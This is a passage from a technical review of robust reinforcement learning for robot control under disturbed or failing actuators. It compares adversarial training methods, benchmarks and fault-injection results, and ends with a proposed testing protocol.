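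The adversary in Reddi and colleagues' tests applied outside forces, but the same idea would fit a PR-MDP. A very high temperature would make the slips random, and a temperature near zero would make them hostile. At α = 0.1, the delivery robot would start on the ledge, which is the better route when slips are random, and switch to the inland route as the slips became more hostile.

The team trained agents on 15 simulated tasks. After training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. In a separate test, they ran each agent without an adversary under changed conditions, such as different mass or friction. The table gives the average change in score relative to plain SAC.

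| Method | Against a new adversary | Under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Strength rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Strength rises as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

SAC was trained without an adversary, yet it was more robust to a new one than every method except QARL. The forces in these tests were strong, and adding noise to the weights did not make training succeed under them.

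The method in the fourth row uses nearly the same rule as QARL but raises the maximum force instead of lowering the temperature. Its poor scores suggest that gradually increasing the difficulty is not enough. This may be because a random adversary at full strength exposes the agent to large pushes in many directions from the start, while a weak one barely disturbs it.

In a maze test, a four-legged robot had to cross an area where the adversary could blow wind from the side. The RARL policy collapsed, but the QARL robot learned to anchor itself with one leg while the others moved it forward. It withstood four times the wind force it had faced in training.

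### Learning from less data

Training two players takes a lot of data. Vinitsky and colleagues used 70 million simulated steps per agent, far more than a real robot could perform. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) reduce the need for data by learning a model of the system and training both players inside it.

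The RH-UCRL algorithm uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the model predicts that a torque will turn a joint by 0.10 radian, give or take 0.02. The algorithm assumes the value between 0.08 and 0.12 that helps the agent most when it plans for the agent, and the value that harms the agent most when it plans for the adversary.

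The two policies then play one episode on the real system, and the new data narrow the range. Both players tend to try actions with uncertain effects, as in ARRLC, the tabular method that outputs certificates. At the end, RH-UCRL returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value it found.

Curi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best robust value tends to zero when the system is smooth and easy enough to model. The bound grows exponentially with episode length, as in the later result by Ganguly and colleagues, so it guarantees little for long tasks.

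In the experiments, the team trained each policy for 200 episodes, then froze it and trained a new adversary against it for another 200. When the adversary shared control of the agent's actions, RH-UCRL matched or beat AR-DDPG in both average and worst-case return in most environments. A version of the algorithm without an adversary had good average returns but very poor worst-case returns. When the adversary applied outside forces instead, RH-UCRL was the only method that found a robust policy for Inverted Pendulum.

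Simplified versions with less exploration did better when the adversary shared the agent's actions than when it applied outside forces. Curi and colleagues suggest that sharing the action space already makes the players explore enough. This fits what Tessler and colleagues found, that PR-MDP training needed data that included the adversary's actions.

The comparison with adversary populations, which used outside forces, is less fair because the populations had 1,000 episodes, whereas Vinitsky's agents trained for at least 70,000. The comparison shows that populations need more data, but does not show that they end up with worse policies. RH-UCRL also has to execute the adversary's actions on the real system while it learns, which would destroy some machines.

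### Calculating the worst disturbance

Few recent methods target disturbed actions. Kim and Sreenath's, for example, deals with changed physics instead. Nie and colleagues do target disturbed actions, but without an adversary network. They use the additive model, with a disturbance δ of at most ε per coordinate. A critic called Q_adv estimates the return when the worst disturbance hits every later action. Its backup is

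Q_adv(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ] ]

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. Like the PR-MDP backup, this one is a contraction, so repeated backups converge to the policy's value against its worst adversary.

The full method, OA-PI, alternates this evaluation with an improvement step that picks the policy with the best worst case under the current Q_adv. No round can lower the robust value, and with exact calculations the process converges to the optimal robust policy. (The last line of the printed proof swaps the maximum over actions and the minimum over disturbances. In the squared-reward example with ε = 0.2 and deterministic actions, this would change the value from 0.64 to 1. The result holds if the original order stays.)

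The version for neural networks, OA-TD3, adds Q_adv to TD3's ordinary critics. To find the worst disturbance δ, it takes 15 to 20 small steps of gradient descent on Q_adv and clips the result to the allowed range. The printed formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus, so as written it would find the most helpful disturbance. The disturbances are used only in the calculations, so the robot never has to execute an adversarial action during training.

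The actor learns from both kinds of critic, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one, but their gradients can conflict. Suppose the actor has two weights, the ordinary critic's gradient is (3, 0) and the gradient of Q_adv is (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average, (1.2, 0.4), improves nominal performance but lowers the robust value. Before averaging, OA-TD3 applies gradient surgery, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. This leaves (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8), whose average, (0.96, 1.12), improves both nominal performance and the robust value.

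Nie and colleagues tested the finished policies under five conditions:

- no disturbance
- random disturbances of any size up to ε
- random disturbances of the full size ε in either direction
- Min-Q, which chooses the δ with the lowest ordinary Q-value
- Min-OA-Q, which chooses the δ with the lowest Q_adv

Min-Q chooses each disturbance as if no others will follow. Min-OA-Q takes the whole run into account, so it can do less damage now in order to do more later. The team trained new critics for each policy they attacked, which makes Min-OA-Q a fairly demanding test.

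The table gives average returns for three of the conditions. "TD3 with noise" trained with random disturbances, and "NR/PR" is the better of the two 2019 models in each case.

| Body and attack | TD3 | TD3 with noise | NR/PR | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, none | 5,548 | 5,330 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant, Min-Q | 3,435 | 3,283 | 184 | 4,928 |
| Ant, Min-OA-Q | 719 | 2,130 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d, none | 3,953 | 3,830 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
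| Walker2d, Min-Q | 1,938 | 3,189 | 2,389 | 4,006 |
| Walker2d, Min-OA-Q | 740 | 1,064 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, none | 3,155 | 2,887 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper, Min-Q | 1,110 | 1,149 | 2,381 | 2,554 |
| Hopper, Min-OA-Q | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
| Half-cheetah, none | 9,745 | 11,167 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| Half-cheetah, Min-Q | 5,984 | 6,379 | 1,323 | 7,786 |
| Half-cheetah, Min-OA-Q | 2,941 | 2,902 | 676 | 3,228 |

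OA-TD3 has the highest average in every row, although some of its leads over the next-best method are smaller than the reported errors. On Ant, random noise in training accounts for most of OA-TD3's improvement over TD3 under Min-OA-Q. The estimated worst case also depends heavily on the attack used. A designer who tested the TD3 policy for Ant only with Min-Q would estimate 3,435, almost five times its return under Min-OA-Q.

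On Hopper, removing gradient surgery cut OA-TD3's return under Min-Q from 2,554 to 1,025, no better than plain TD3. A separate test with PPO shows the benefit of planning for later disturbances. Under Min-OA-Q on Hopper, the full method scored 2,575, the same method with an ordinary critic in place of Q_adv scored 1,852, and plain PPO scored 1,473.

Even OA-TD3 lost most of its return at the attack strength it had trained for. On Walker2d, the Min-OA-Q attack cut its return from 4,725 to 1,172 at ε = 0.2, but only to 4,099 at ε = 0.1. OA-TD3 also took 5.4 hours to train, compared with 1.9 hours for TD3 over the same number of steps, mostly because of the search for δ.

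### How fair the comparison with the 2019 models is

Taking the better of the two older models in each row slightly favours them, but the rest of the design puts them at a disadvantage. Nie and colleagues trained them with the settings recommended in 2019, which Tessler's team had chosen for DDPG on Hopper. Nie and colleagues tuned ε and the weight between the critics for their own method, but did not tune the older models in the same way. They also do not state which learner the older models used.

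The disturbance strengths did not match either. In an NR-MDP with the recommended α of 0.1, the adversary can move an idle motor by 0.1. The attacks on Walker2d could move it by 0.2, the strength used to train OA-TD3. These attacks also added the disturbance to the action, as in OA-TD3's training.

The score of 705 on Ant is weak evidence against action adversaries. When Vinitsky's team trained PPO on Ant against a single adversary that added its action to the agent's, the average return over a range of masses and frictions was 6,349, compared with 6,336 without an adversary. The low score is therefore more likely due to the older learner or its settings than to the adversary.

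The table shows that the 2019 training method is no longer competitive, but not that the PR-MDP and NR-MDP are poor objectives. A fairer test of the objectives would train TD3 on each model and tune α for each body. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained TD3 on the NR-MDP, at α = 0.1 and 0.2, but tested it on new masses and frictions rather than on these attacks.

### Robustness without an adversary

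Eysenbach and Levine argued in 2022 that SAC's bonus for randomness can produce some robustness by itself. The bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability across actions.

For a single choice among n actions, the expected reward plus the bonus equals, apart from a constant, the worst expected reward when an adversary can subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action a. The adversary must keep the average of exp(Δ(a)/τ) over the actions at or below 1. Suppose two actions earn 10 and 9.5, and τ is 1. Always choosing the first guarantees only 9.31, because the adversary can subtract about 0.69 from its reward. Choosing it 62% of the time, as the bonus encourages, guarantees 9.78.

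This adversary changes rewards, while the one in a PR-MDP or NR-MDP changes actions. The bonus can still help against disturbed actions because it favours actions whose neighbours are also good. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is 1 in a band 0.1 wide, 0.9 in a separate band 0.6 wide, and 0 elsewhere. Without the bonus, the policy chooses the narrow band, where a shift of 0.1 can reduce the reward to 0. With the bonus at τ = 0.1, it chooses the wide band 69% of the time.

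If a disturbance then shifts every action by 0.1, the average reward of the randomised policy falls from 0.93 to about 0.52. A policy that always aimed at the middle of the wide band would still earn 0.9. The bonus therefore gives partial protection. It takes less computation than training against an adversary, but it protects less than planning for the disturbance.

Random actions also prepare an agent poorly for a steady push. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a robot trained against a highly random opponent learns that the wind cancels out on average. The robot's own random actions have the same effect if it draws a new one at every step.

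Noise in the weights changes the whole policy rather than one action. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained a single agent with this noise. In theory, the probability that the agent settles on a given set of weights is then proportional to exp(J/λ), where J is the expected return and λ depends on the amount of noise, so the agent is more likely to end up in a broad region of good weights than at a narrow peak. They recommend this version in practice because it needs no adversary and takes no more computation than ordinary DDPG.

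The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training improves on SAC. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' tests on new masses and frictions, TD3 with an NR-MDP adversary and noisy weights beat SAC on every body except Walker. In Reddi and colleagues' tests with outside forces, most adversarial methods beat SAC when conditions changed but did worse than SAC when facing a new adversary. A designer should therefore try SAC and noisy weights first, and add an adversary only if it improves results on the expected fault.

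## Testing policies on noisy, saturated and failing actuators

A cart rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its motor can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second, so at full braking it needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. An ordinary policy that is rewarded more for arriving sooner starts braking 2 metres from the wall.

In an NR-MDP with α = 0.1, the adversary can combine the agent's full braking with its own full acceleration, so the cart slows by only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 metres per second every second and needs 2.5 metres to stop. The last column of the table shows the loss from keeping this longer margin when nothing interferes and the cart brakes evenly over the distance.

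| α | Guaranteed deceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Time lost without a disturbance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

The robust policy therefore brakes earlier. The braking distance it needs grows quickly as α approaches 0.5, where no distance is enough. With α = 0.1, the robust policy also stops in time with a worn brake that delivers 80% of the commanded force, while the ordinary policy hits the wall at 0.89 metres per second. If the brake delivers only 60%, the robust policy hits the wall too, at 1 metre per second.

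In a PR-MDP with α = 0.1, the average deceleration is also 0.8, but the car brakes fully 90% of the time and accelerates fully the other 10%. If the controller acts twice a second, a slip (one step of full acceleration) at the start adds 2.25 metres to the stopping distance, and even a slip at 0.5 metres per second adds 0.75. The 2.5 metres that always suffice in the NR-MDP are therefore enough only if all four braking steps occur without a slip, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. With 3.33 metres available, the probability of stopping in time rises to 77%, and with 5 metres it rises to 94%.

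No finite margin raises it to 100%, because any number of slips in a row is possible. Faster control helps, since slips average out over more steps. At ten decisions a second, the stopping distance has a mean of 2.56 metres and a standard deviation of 0.47 metres. The best margin in the PR-MDP depends on how heavily the reward penalises a collision relative to lost time.

All of this follows from the models, but there are fewer observations of robust policies behaving this way. Klima and colleagues' agents kept further from hazards in grid worlds, but studies of neural networks mostly report returns, which do not show whether a robot brakes earlier or takes shorter steps. The clearest descriptions of how motion changes come from experiments that inject faults into walking robots.

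### Searching for the most harmful joint fault

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, looked for faults that make a trained robot fall. They multiplied each joint's torque command by its own constant, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and kept the constants fixed for the whole run. A fixed multiplier is closer to a worn or badly modelled motor than a perturbation that an adversary can change at every step is.

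Differential evolution was the best of their three search methods. It keeps a population of candidate faults, combines them into new ones and retains those that lower the return. It needs only the returns, so it works on any policy. But it is slow, because scoring each candidate meant averaging the returns of 100 simulated walks, and a search on the four-legged Ant took up to 21 hours.

Ant's returns dropped clearly once ε reached 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the most harmful fault disturbed three of the four legs and barely affected the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. The search concentrated on the hip and ankle motors of the leg the robot relied on most. It strengthened them, and the extra upward force tipped the robot over.

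An NR-MDP policy could pass every test on weak motors and still fail on motors that overshoot large commands, because the NR-MDP does not cover them.

The same attack did not lower the returns of Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, even at ε = 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training, or that its torques affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. The returns may also understate the damage, because the reward includes 5 points for every step the robot stays up and only 3 for each metre per second of forward speed. A robot that slowed down but stayed upright would therefore keep much of its score.

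In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues applied random multipliers, and multipliers found by search, to the actions of policies trained only on recorded data. These policies were more fragile than policies trained by trial and error in the simulator. Their fragility depended on how many different states and actions the recordings covered.

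Adding recordings with disturbed actions did not help. Methods that learn from recordings keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, and these recordings came from robots that had not learned to cope with the disturbance. This limits what an engineer can expect from old logs. In Tessler and colleagues' off-policy test, the NR-MDP kept most of its advantage without executing the adversary's actions, but the actor was still collecting new data.

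### Benchmarks with disturbed actions

Two public benchmarks let a designer disturb actions without writing the code from scratch. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both as new and less widely used than general tools for testing robustness in machine learning.

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which contains six simulated MuJoCo bodies and a wrapper for adversaries that share the agent's controls. The wrapper is called "ProbabilisticActionRobust", but it blends the agent's and adversary's actions, as in the NR-MDP. Its parameter α is the agent's share of the blend, so a designer who sets α to 0.1 expecting a mild adversary gives that adversary 90% of the action.

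Zouitine and colleagues trained five TD3-based methods on five of the bodies, with ten seeds each. They then varied three physical parameters at once over wide ranges. For example, the mass of Ant's torso ranged from about a third to nine times its normal value. One of the methods, M2TD3, trains an adversary that picks such parameters directly. The scores below are scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

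| Method | Worst parameters | Average over parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The NR-MDP did worse than no robust training. Its low worst-case score comes mainly from one body, a humanoid that has to stand up, on which even TD3's results varied greatly between seeds. Without that body, the score would be about −0.18. The average-case result is stronger evidence against the method, because the NR-MDP did worse than TD3 on four of the five bodies, all except Ant.

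This result provides little evidence about weak motors, because the NR-MDP adversary largely cannot imitate friction or a ninefold torso mass. But it is evidence against using the NR-MDP as a general remedy for an inaccurate simulator, which was one of the hopes in 2019. Domain randomisation had an advantage because it trained on the kinds of change used in the test.

The team also ran each NR-MDP policy against the adversary it had trained with. The returns were high, including 10,990 on Half-Cheetah and 5,580 on Ant. Those returns alone would mislead a designer about whether the policies were ready for a different body.

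*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider choice. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and it can act at every step, at intervals or only during testing. Disturbances that act only during testing matter for actuators. When the team added random noise to half-cheetah's observations or actions, PPO's returns fell as the noise grew, and fell fastest when the noise appeared only after training.

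*Robust Gymnasium* also disturbed the actions of a two-legged walker that had to respect a safety limit. The learner CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO did better with disturbances during training than without them. Tessler and colleagues had found a similar benefit in 2019. The main tests of robust learners in *Robust Gymnasium* changed the environment rather than the actions, so they don't rank methods for faulty actuators.

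### One cautious policy, random faults or diagnosis

A designer can prepare a robot for faults in three ways. Training against an adversary produces one cautious policy for all conditions. Training on random faults produces a policy that does well on average over those faults. A policy can also estimate the fault from recent experience and adapt to it.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo compared the second and third approaches with ordinary training. Their estimator uses the last ten observations and actions to output a health value for each joint, which the policy receives as an extra input. The policy without an estimator was trained on the same random faults for the same length of time. In testing, the affected joints had health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. The table gives average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the robot arm.

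| Task | Ordinary training | Random faults | Random faults and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

On the four walking tasks in the table, training with random faults alone gave a quarter of the total improvement or less. In stacking, it made the policy slightly worse. A policy that cannot tell which joint is weak has to choose actions that are tolerable for every fault, and when the faults require opposite corrections, the compromise may not work for any of them. A single number for the robot's overall health also worked less well than a separate value for each joint, reaching 82% of the full method's performance.

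In one simulated run, five of Go2's joints weakened after 1.5 seconds. The ordinary policy lost its balance, while the policy with the health estimate shifted effort to the other joints and kept walking forwards.

However, the simulated faults were milder than they sound. On Go2 and Cassie, the policy's output is an offset from a default joint angle, and the health value multiplies this offset. At a health value of 0, the motor still works fully and holds the joint at its default angle, whereas a joint without power would go limp. At 0.5, a policy with access to this value can restore the intended angle by doubling its command, unless a limit prevents it. This probably helps explain why Cassie still had an average return of 40.5 with six to eight of its twelve joints affected, compared with 3.9 under the ordinary policy.

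The averages also don't show that diagnosis sometimes failed to help. The ordinary policy did at least as well in 16% of the fault conditions on Cassie and 18% of those on the arm. A designer concerned with the worst case would want to know which conditions these were.

Gravina and colleagues simulated a loss of power by scaling the torque itself. In each training episode, one random joint of the quadruped Kyon weakened at a random moment. The weakened joint initially kept 25% of its normal torque. Each time the robot coped with the fault, this level was lowered by 1.25 percentage points, until it reached zero. The policy received no fault signal. During training, it learned to use its recent observations to reproduce an internal summary that the critic had computed with knowledge of the fault.

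Memory mattered a great deal. Adding one past observation to the present one gave the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. At 50 decisions a second, two observations are 0.02 seconds apart. The benefit of memory fits the poor results of random faults alone in Zhang, Wang and Zuo's experiment, because a policy usually has to compare what it commanded with what happened next to notice that a joint is weak.

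The policy could also change how often the robot stepped. In the three-legged gait that followed a knee failure on flat ground, Kyon sped up its step rhythm while one leg carried the body and slowed it while two did. A comparison policy with no control over the rhythm also switched to three legs, but its feet touched the ground irregularly and its working joints moved more jerkily. When a hip failed, the affected leg still helped support the robot.

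Caution and diagnosis suit different situations. If the cart's brake has dropped to 60%, the cart needs 3.33 metres to stop, whether or not the policy has detected the fault. A policy that starts to brake 2 metres from the wall and only then discovers the weakness cannot stop in time. It could not have discovered the fault while cruising, because the brake was idle. Only a policy that brakes early or tests the brake beforehand avoids the wall.

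A walking robot has more options after a fault. It can put its weight on other legs, shorten its steps or change its rhythm, and the right choice depends on which joint has failed. A fixed, memoryless policy can respond to the robot's posture but cannot tell a weak left knee from a push that produced the same posture. Zhong and colleagues point out that mounting an arm on the robot makes the choice harder, because the arm shifts the centre of mass and the body has to lean for it to reach.

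A cautious policy should do best when the fault is brief, when it changes faster than an estimator can follow, or when the first mistake is fatal. Random-fault training suits mild faults that call for roughly the same response. Diagnosing the fault should work best when it lasts and the machine has another way to do the job. Neither Zhang, Wang and Zuo nor Gravina and colleagues included a PR-MDP or NR-MDP policy in their comparisons, so these predictions rest more on reasoning than on direct comparison.

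A designer could also combine the approaches by giving an NR-MDP policy the health estimate and letting the adversary act only within the estimate's margin of error. The robot would then need a large safety margin only when the estimate was uncertain.

### Results on real robots

No published work appears to test PR-MDP or NR-MDP training on a physical robot. Tessler et al., Kamalaruban et al., Nie et al. and Zouitine et al. all worked in simulators. The closest hardware evidence comes from related methods.

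Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, against a learned attacker in simulation. The attacker could alter the robot's observations, actions, joint controller gains and torques. It was rewarded for tilting the robot or making it fall, and received a fixed penalty for each step on which it attacked. Because of this penalty, which works much like the disturbance penalty in H-infinity control, the attacker learned to wait until the robot was vulnerable. It did almost nothing on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb a stair.

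The team also trained robots against an attacker that interfered at every step, as the adversary in an NR-MDP can. As the permitted disturbance grew, these robots became too cautious, and without disturbances they did worse than robots trained with domain randomisation. Training against the selective attacker caused a smaller loss. An NR-MDP adversary can also choose not to interfere in some states, but its objective doesn't reward this.

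On the real G1, the team compared this training with domain randomisation over the same range of disturbances, with 20 attempts on each surface.

| Surface | Domain randomisation | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five surfaces, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts after adversarial training and 64 of 100 after domain randomisation. The adversarially trained policy also tripped and slipped less often on slopes and stairs. In a separate test, it completed a 48-second dance, while the policy trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds. With 20 attempts per surface, the success rate on any one surface is uncertain (the 95% interval for 18 successes out of 20 is 68% to 99%), but adversarial training had the higher rate on all five.

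This is good evidence that training against an adversary in simulation can help on hardware. But every motor worked normally, so the results don't show whether it helps with actuator faults. They also don't separate the effect of disturbing actions from the effect of disturbing observations.

Gravina and colleagues tested an actuator fault on the physical robot Kyon. They scaled the torque command in software so that the rear-left knee suddenly lost power, and Kyon kept walking on flat ground. They published this run as a sequence of photographs, without a success rate over repeated trials. They ran the harder tests, on stairs and on ramps of up to 13 degrees, in simulation.

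### A test protocol

The tests below run from mild to severe. The settings are for an NR-MDP policy with α = 0.1 and actions between −1 and 1, and a designer using another α can scale them. At α = 0.1, the model covers motor strength and torque limits down to 80% of normal, so each fault test has one setting at the edge of this range and others beyond it.

1. Nominal run. Execute every command exactly, and compare the return with that of the same learner trained without an adversary.
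2. Random noise. Add an error of up to 0.1 to each command, first drawing a new error at every step and then keeping one for the whole run, which is often worse.
3. Torque cap. Limit all motors to 80% of full torque, then to 60%.
4. Lasting fault in one joint. Part-way through a run, reduce one motor to 80%, 50%, 10% and finally 0% of its torque. Repeat this for every joint, and test a locked joint and a motor that is 20% too strong as well.
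5. Learned attack. Freeze the policy and train several new adversaries against it at α = 0.1, each from a different random start. Keep the lowest return.
6. Greater strengths. Repeat the learned attack at α = 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3.

The noise test for a PR-MDP policy should replace commands with random actions at rate α. Another test should make the same number of replacements in bursts, which the model does not cover.

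The order matters because each step reveals weaknesses that the earlier ones can miss. In Nie and colleagues' tests on Ant, a policy trained by plain PPO scored 2,964 without disturbances, 2,429 with random ones and −114 under the strongest attack. Similarly, in the humanoid experiment's simulations, policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94% of runs with random disturbances but in none against the learned attacker.

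A learned attack gives only an upper bound on the robust value. If the attack does less harm than random noise of the same strength, the attacker has failed to learn and the test gives no information about the policy. Differential evolution is a useful second check because it doesn't need a critic or gradients.

Testing at strengths beyond the training α shows how the policy fails. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) plots the return against the size of the change and uses the area under the curve to summarise robustness. The curve is worth keeping too, because two policies with the same area can fail very differently. The cart with a margin of 2.5 metres stops in time up to α = 0.1, but hits the wall at 0.7 metres per second when α = 0.15 and at 1.4 metres per second when α = 0.3. If such a collision is unacceptable, the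 designer should train for more than the expected disturbance. Nie and colleagues found that their method performed best against attacks of size 0.2 when trained at strengths between 0.2 and 0.25.

Learned attacks are best kept to the simulator, but a designer can repeat the nominal run and the milder faults on the real machine, injecting the faults in software and keeping the robot on a safety line. Da and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and on the real machine, using the same measure. If this gap is already large in the nominal run, the simulated fault tests are poor predictors of how the policy will perform on the machine.

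A collapse in nominal performance is one result that should stop a deployment. The model gives a rough idea of how much nominal performance a robust policy should lose. At α = 0.1, the robust policy takes 2.5 seconds to move the cart a distance that an ordinary policy covers in 2.25 seconds. A loss as large as that of the 2019 models on half-cheetah, in Nie and colleagues' comparison with TD3, suggests failed training rather than reasonable caution.

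A policy can also succeed only against the adversary it trained with. Testing it against adversaries from other training runs, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, reveals this problem. More training against the same adversary is unlikely to help.

The last is a robust value close to what the machine would earn by doing nothing. Many simulated robots receive a reward just for staying upright. Ant earns 1 point per step under the reward that Otomo and colleagues list, so standing still for a full run of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. The action-robust policies in Nie and colleagues' tests scored less than that on Ant, even without a disturbance.
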